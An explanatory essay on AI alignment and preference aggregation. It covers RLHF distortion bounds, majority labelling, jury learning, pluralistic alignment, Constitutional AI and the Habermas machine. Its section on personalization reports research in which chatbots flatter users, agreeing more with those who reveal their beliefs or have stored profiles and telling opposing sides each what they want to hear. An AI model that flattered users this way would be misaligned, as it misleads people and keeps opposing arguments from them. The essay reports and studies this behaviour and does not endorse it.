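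Naming a single winner can also make a narrow lead look decisive. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, one set of answers won on 57 of the 107 prompts and another on 14. But most judges accepted the first set's answers on 79 prompts and the second set's on 73. The gap in wins may come partly from how the researchers broke ties, which are common with only three judges.

### How much satisfaction can a method lose?

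Gölz and colleagues compare training methods by how much average satisfaction, or utility, they can lose by learning from comparisons. They suppose that each person values each answer at some number between 0 and 1, and define a method's distortion as

$$\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method}}$$

A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, people get a third of the satisfaction they could have had. Each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a number $c$ multiplies the difference in utility. The larger $c$ is, the more consistently people choose what they value more. If someone values two answers at 0.6 and 0.4, they pick the better one 73% of the time when $c$ is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

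Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Take $c = 5$ and suppose 20% of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks X over any rival 99% of the time, and the majority picks the rival 62% of the time. Overall, X wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. No method can tell X from the rest, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many answers, any method will probably miss X and lose a factor of 2.5 in average utility.

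Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. Nash learning achieves exactly this value. For the Borda count, they could show only that the distortion is at least about $c$ when $c$ is large and never more than the square of the formula. That left open whether ordinary RLHF was slightly worse than Nash learning or much worse.

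Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice the formula.

| $c$ | Nash learning | Borda count, limit proved in 2025 | Borda count, limit proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

The same limit applies to the Copeland rule. Random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie but does much worse, because its distortion grows in proportion to the number of answers.

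The 2026 result assumes no limit on how far training can move the chatbot from the original model, but RLHF normally penalizes moving away. Gölz and colleagues show that when this distance is limited, ordinary RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $c$, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. In their example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other answers, which the original model does give, in the wrong order. Because the chatbot cannot move far enough to give the popular answer, it learns to give the worse of the other two.

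This example depends on evaluators seeing answers unlike the ones the chatbot usually produces. In standard training, evaluators compare the chatbot's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case. Nash learning therefore has the better guarantee, but the theory does not show that switching to it would noticeably improve ordinary chatbots.

Combining real people's preferences may also work much better than the worst case suggests. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, so they could check average satisfaction directly. They trained on one simulated comparison per person. Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28 in the group it served worst, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have given its members 28% more satisfaction. The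 paper's own method reduced this to 1.08. It also matches the best possible guarantee for every group that the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. It does this by taking users' group memberships into account, so it no longer aims at one target for everyone.

### Who chooses the rule?

A developer who pools comparisons is already using some rule to settle disagreements. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, along with whose feedback they collect and in what form. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to improve feedback on factual questions, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They suggest choosing evaluators with methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. Other people might have to speak for those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as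 small children.

Their main point is hard to dispute, because the data alone cannot determine the choice between A and B in the five-person example. Disclosing the method also gives people something specific to criticise. If a hospital says it used a Borda count, a patient can object that a rule nobody wanted affected the result, or that slight preferences counted as much as strong ones.

But choosing a rule openly doesn't settle which rule to choose. A committee could vote on it, but its members' preferences among voting rules can form a cycle too. Someone eventually has to adopt a procedure that no earlier vote has approved, and give reasons for it.

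### Do the preferences deserve to be followed?

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight answers from people who have no opinion, rewrite questions that people interpret differently, and treat opinions formed on the spot with caution. They would use methods for combining diverse preferences only on answers that reflect real preferences. These steps would make the count a better record of what people want.

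A preference can also be sincere and consistent but still wrong to hold. Suppose every member of a panel wants the hospital to put Roma patients at the bottom of the waiting list. Any method that respects unanimity must then rank that policy above the alternatives. Arrow's conditions cannot exclude this result, because they concern how a ranking depends on people's preferences, not what those preferences are about. Weighting preferences by strength can make the result worse, since a fanatic's preference then counts for more than a tolerant person's.

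Defenders of voting can reply that it is meant to let people who disagree settle fairly on a common policy, not to prove that the policy is right. This is a good defence when everyone affected has a say and all the options are tolerable. It does not help a Roma patient whom the panel left out or outvoted.

The hospital could instead rule out some options before anyone votes. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys, the vast majority of people thought race should play no part in who gets a kidney. If most people came to favour using race, the hospital would still have reason to forbid it. That reason would have to come from a moral argument about how patients should be treated, because the vote would support allowing it.

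## Can a system be trained without settling the disagreement?

A hospital needs one rule for allocating kidneys, so it has to settle disagreements about that rule somehow. Other systems can leave disagreements unresolved. A chatbot can describe several opinions about the rule, and a filter for abusive comments can predict how different readers would react before anyone decides whose reaction counts.

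### What a majority label throws away

Developers often settle disagreements before training by replacing several people's labels with the most common one. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and Muhumuza and colleagues found that the crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on majority labels gets no information about whether all three agreed or split two to one.

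The lost labels are spread unevenly. Of the 950 test-set posts with disputed labels, 405 (42.6%) split people only between "hateful" and "offensive". An equal division among the three possible pairs of labels would have given each pair at most a third.

The researchers then tried two ways of keeping the disagreement. One classifier learned each label's share of the vote, such as two thirds hateful and one third offensive. Another had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs for new posts.

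| Classifier learned | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Shares of the vote | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training recovers what the majority label discards, and that developers should collect labels differently, for example on a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because they are scored against the majority label, so a classifier that gave dissenters more weight would score lower. The fall in confidence is more informative, since a classifier ought to be less sure about posts that divide people. Averaging 106 outputs also works much like a vote, so the dissenters are outnumbered again at the last step.

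### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also models each annotator, but lets a developer choose whose predicted judgments to combine. It used 107,620 social-media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had stated their gender, race, political affiliation and other characteristics.

1. A network learns to predict the rating that each annotator would give to a new comment. It combines the text with what it has learned about that person and about the groups the person belongs to. Most people rated only about 20 comments, so the group information helps to fill the gaps.
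2. The developer describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men.
3. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict, and a value of 1 or more counts as toxic. The spread among the juries shows how far the verdict depends on which individuals the software happened to draw.

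Suppose the women's predicted ratings of a comment average 1.3 and the men's 0.8. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.05, so the filter labels the comment toxic. With four women and eight men, the average is 0.97 and the comment passes. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict, which shows a developer how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

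The network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, and jury learning reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

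The researchers asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data. These juries reversed the standard classifier's verdict on an average of 13.6% of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but there is no answer key to check whether the new verdicts were better.

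The main objection is that someone still has to settle the disagreement, because the comment either stays up or comes down. Gordon and colleagues accept this and want developers to make the choice openly. They warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The simulated jurors also never discuss the case, so they can't change each other's minds.

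### Several answers instead of one

A chatbot has more freedom than a filter, because it can answer a disputed question in more than one way. Suppose someone asks whether a city should have more car-free streets. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that a pluralistic model might do:

- Present all the reasonable views, such as more car-free streets, more of them with exemptions, and no change. This is Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
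- Answer from a perspective that the user specifies, for example one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. This is steerable pluralism.
- Give each answer as often as some population does. If half of the city's residents want more car-free streets, the model recommends them half of the time. This is distributional pluralism.

Each form suits a different job. Overton pluralism helps someone who wants advice, but it can create false balance if the model presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Steerable pluralism lets people customise a system, but a model told to answer as an elderly person may produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, since two people who ask the same question could get opposite recommendations by chance.

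A model can also match a population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps these two figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

### Do chatbots cover the range of views?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Each participant wrote an opinion on each of three questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight chatbots' answers represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group participants with similar views. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's average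 rating was at least 4.

Participants fell into six groups on gun control. An answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would cover two of the six views and score 0.33. If each group were weighted by its size, the same answer would score 0.66.

The eight chatbots' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The score rose only to 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight represented it. With weighting, the average was 0.48, below the 0.52 that a chatbot would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. The chatbots therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

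These scores may be too pessimistic. About 60 people answered each question and formed roughly six groups, so some groups had only a handful of members, and a few harsh ratings could change a view from covered to uncovered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also point out that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it. Newer models have since replaced the chatbots tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the study is better evidence of what to measure than of how current systems perform.

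A bland answer can easily seem neutral while leaving out most people's reasons, so seeming neutral is a poor substitute for covering more views. Other researchers had measured how politically slanted people found the answers from seven of the chatbots, and the chatbots that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, though seven is too few to establish a pattern.

Developers can train a model directly to give several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. But a developer who rewards the number of perspectives may get padded answers. According to *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains, and they misread concessions.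 A person who writes "buses are slow, I admit, but we need more of them" has expressed only one view.

### When personalization becomes flattery

Coverage can also shrink when a user tells a chatbot what they think. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' answers with the claims people had made in online discussions. The chatbots covered fewer of these claims when the user had revealed a belief.

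*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that agreeing with each user undermines pluralism, even if a model's answers include every view. Suppose a chatbot tells supporters of a wealth tax that the tax is fair and tells opponents that it is theft. Its answers as a whole match the population's split of opinion, but no user hears an opposing argument from it.

Stored information about users seems to increase the risk. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of interaction history from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when they had access to this history, and stored profiles summarising a person had the largest effect (45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some models also became more agreeable when the added text did not come from a real user, so part of the effect may be unrelated to learning a person's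 values.

Training a model to represent a group has more mixed effects. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer survey questions as each of 13 American groups does, such as Democrats, Republicans or people on low incomes. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the best training method led models to pick their own group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29%. Every group gained, but the gap between how well the models matched Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled.

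The researchers also showed the models accounts of personal conflicts written by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed these writers less than before. Most of those trained on Democrats' answers affirmed them more, but were also less likely to abandon a correct factual answer when challenged. Sycophancy therefore did not rise generally, though the tests deliberately omitted any sign of the user's identity, so they did not measure flattery of a known user. The training data also contained only each group's most common answer, which leaves out dissenters within the group just as a majority label does.

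Some evidence suggests that pluralistic training can reduce flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method made a model less sycophantic on four datasets. One test gave the model each side's account of the same conflict. A model that tells both sides they were not at fault must be flattering one of them, and this happened less often with the new method than with the alternatives.

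Even honest personalization does not suit every decision. If each transplant surgeon had an assistant that followed the surgeon's own values, a parent's chance of getting the kidney would depend on which surgeon was on duty. People can disagree about the rule in such cases, but the system has to apply the same one to everybody.

### Agreeing on principles instead of cases

People who disagree about a particular answer may still accept the same general principle. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model using a written list of principles called a constitution.

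1. The model answers prompts that are likely to provoke harmful responses. It then criticises each answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it, and developers train it on the rewritten versions.
2. The trained model writes two answers to each new prompt. A model acting as evaluator reads both, together with a principle drawn at random, and gives a probability that each answer fits the principle better.
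3. A reward model learns from these probabilities, and training continues as in RLHF. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful, while the constitution governed harmlessness.

Anthropic's staff wrote the first constitutions. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write another. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

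Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. The platform's score roughly multiplies the two groups' support. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 100% in one group and 55% in the other scores 0.55, although the average of the two is 77.5%. The researchers combined similar statements and rewrote them as principles for the model. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

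*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public's model was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this project to Claude 3's constitution.

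This shows that public input can shape a model without making it less capable. It does not show that the model represents the public's disagreements better, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues note nobody had tested directly. The selection of statements even worked against representing those disagreements. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the constitution left out both, and a model asked about compulsory vaccination would have to base its answer on something other than the constitution.

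In a 2025 project on "collective alignment", OpenAI used people's judgments of specific cases to revise its principles. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed, and where they differed, OpenAI's researchers used people's explanations to draft changes to the document. The company adopted some of the changes, but declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of mass persuasion. The immediate result was a revised document, so the effect on ChatGPT's answers is harder to judge than in Anthropic's comparison of two models.

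### How disagreement returns

Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give balanced information that reflects all sides. A user then asks whether the city should clear a homeless encampment next to a school. One person thinks a balanced answer gives equal space to the arguments for and against. Another thinks it has to include the views of the people living in the camp, whom news reports seldom quote. A third wants it to focus on what happened in cities that cleared similar camps.

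All three accept the principle but would choose different answers. A model that labels the data chooses among these readings thousands of times, and the people who approved the principle never see the choices. Detailed guidelines would narrow the choice, as they did for Röttger and colleagues' annotators, but whoever writes them has to resolve the disputed cases first.

Principles can also conflict. One about respecting the user's choices and another about preventing harm may support different answers to someone who plans to fast for three weeks. The labelling model applies one randomly drawn principle at a time, so the reward model learns a mixture that depends partly on how many principles of each kind the constitution contains. A drafter who states the same concern in three principles therefore gives it more influence without a vote.

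### The Habermas machine

People's views can also change when they hear each other's reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair decisions come from a free exchange of reasons. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments, mostly in groups of about five.

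1. Each member of a group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the ones with the best predicted support.
4. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members choose again.

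In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a fairly narrow margin. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, who earned extra money for writing statements the group liked, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

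After the process, agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points. The final statements generally followed the majority but gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms. In a useful replication, the same team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

Greater agreement does not show that anyone's judgment improved. The Habermas machine does not check facts, so a group can unite around a false claim. It also learns to write statements people will endorse, and vague statements are easy to endorse. Both sides might accept that "young people deserve a greater voice in politics" and still disagree about the voting age. Participants also never talk to each other directly, so the process leaves out much of what Habermas meant by deliberation.

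People may not want such a mediator. In a survey of about 1,850 people in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that respondents were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by people, and expected it to be of lower quality. Respondents who viewed AI favourably minded less, so the people who took part might differ from those who stayed away.

A statement with broad support can also leave out small groups. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which has AI agents play the part of lawmakers, measures this by counting how many factions, whatever their size, feel represented by a compromise. In its example, four factions have five, four, two and two members, and the compromise satisfies the two larger ones. It therefore satisfies nine of the 13 lawmakers but only half of the factions.

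A deliberation produces a statement that a developer could use in training as a label or a principle. The statement may rest on better reasons than a quick vote. But members who continue to disagree with it are still outvoted, and a principle from deliberation needs interpreting like any other.

### Who is consulted, and which views are excluded

The results of each of these methods can depend heavily on which people it draws on. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the country's privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while in East Malaysia, 65% preferred equal treatment. A jury, constitution or deliberating group drawn mostly from the Malay respondents would probably favour the privileges, while one drawn mostly from East Malaysia would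 probably favour equal treatment.

Practical decisions exclude people too. Zhao and colleagues built their groups from survey categories, so they had to drop respondents who leaned towards neither party or whose gender was not one of the two options. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited only English speakers in the United States. Both teams state these limits, but a company that used their data to train a chatbot for worldwide use would leave out the same people.

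Developers also have to decide which views to leave out. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or large parts of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions, such as safety. Popularity alone would admit common prejudices and exclude new moral ideas, as Talat and colleagues' examples of anti-Roma prejudice and the abolition of slavery suggest.

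A view can also be missing because nobody offered it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people who choose among candidate answers cannot select an opinion that is not on the list. Polis lets participants add their own statements, but somebody still moderates those statements.

Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones, so that people can see whose judgments a system follows and argue for changes. A developer could likewise publish who took part in writing a constitution and which statements its drafters rejected. A Roma organisation could then object that nobody had asked its members, and so could a group that wants Roma patients treated worse. The developer would have to accept one objection and reject the other, which it could not do by giving every view equal weight.
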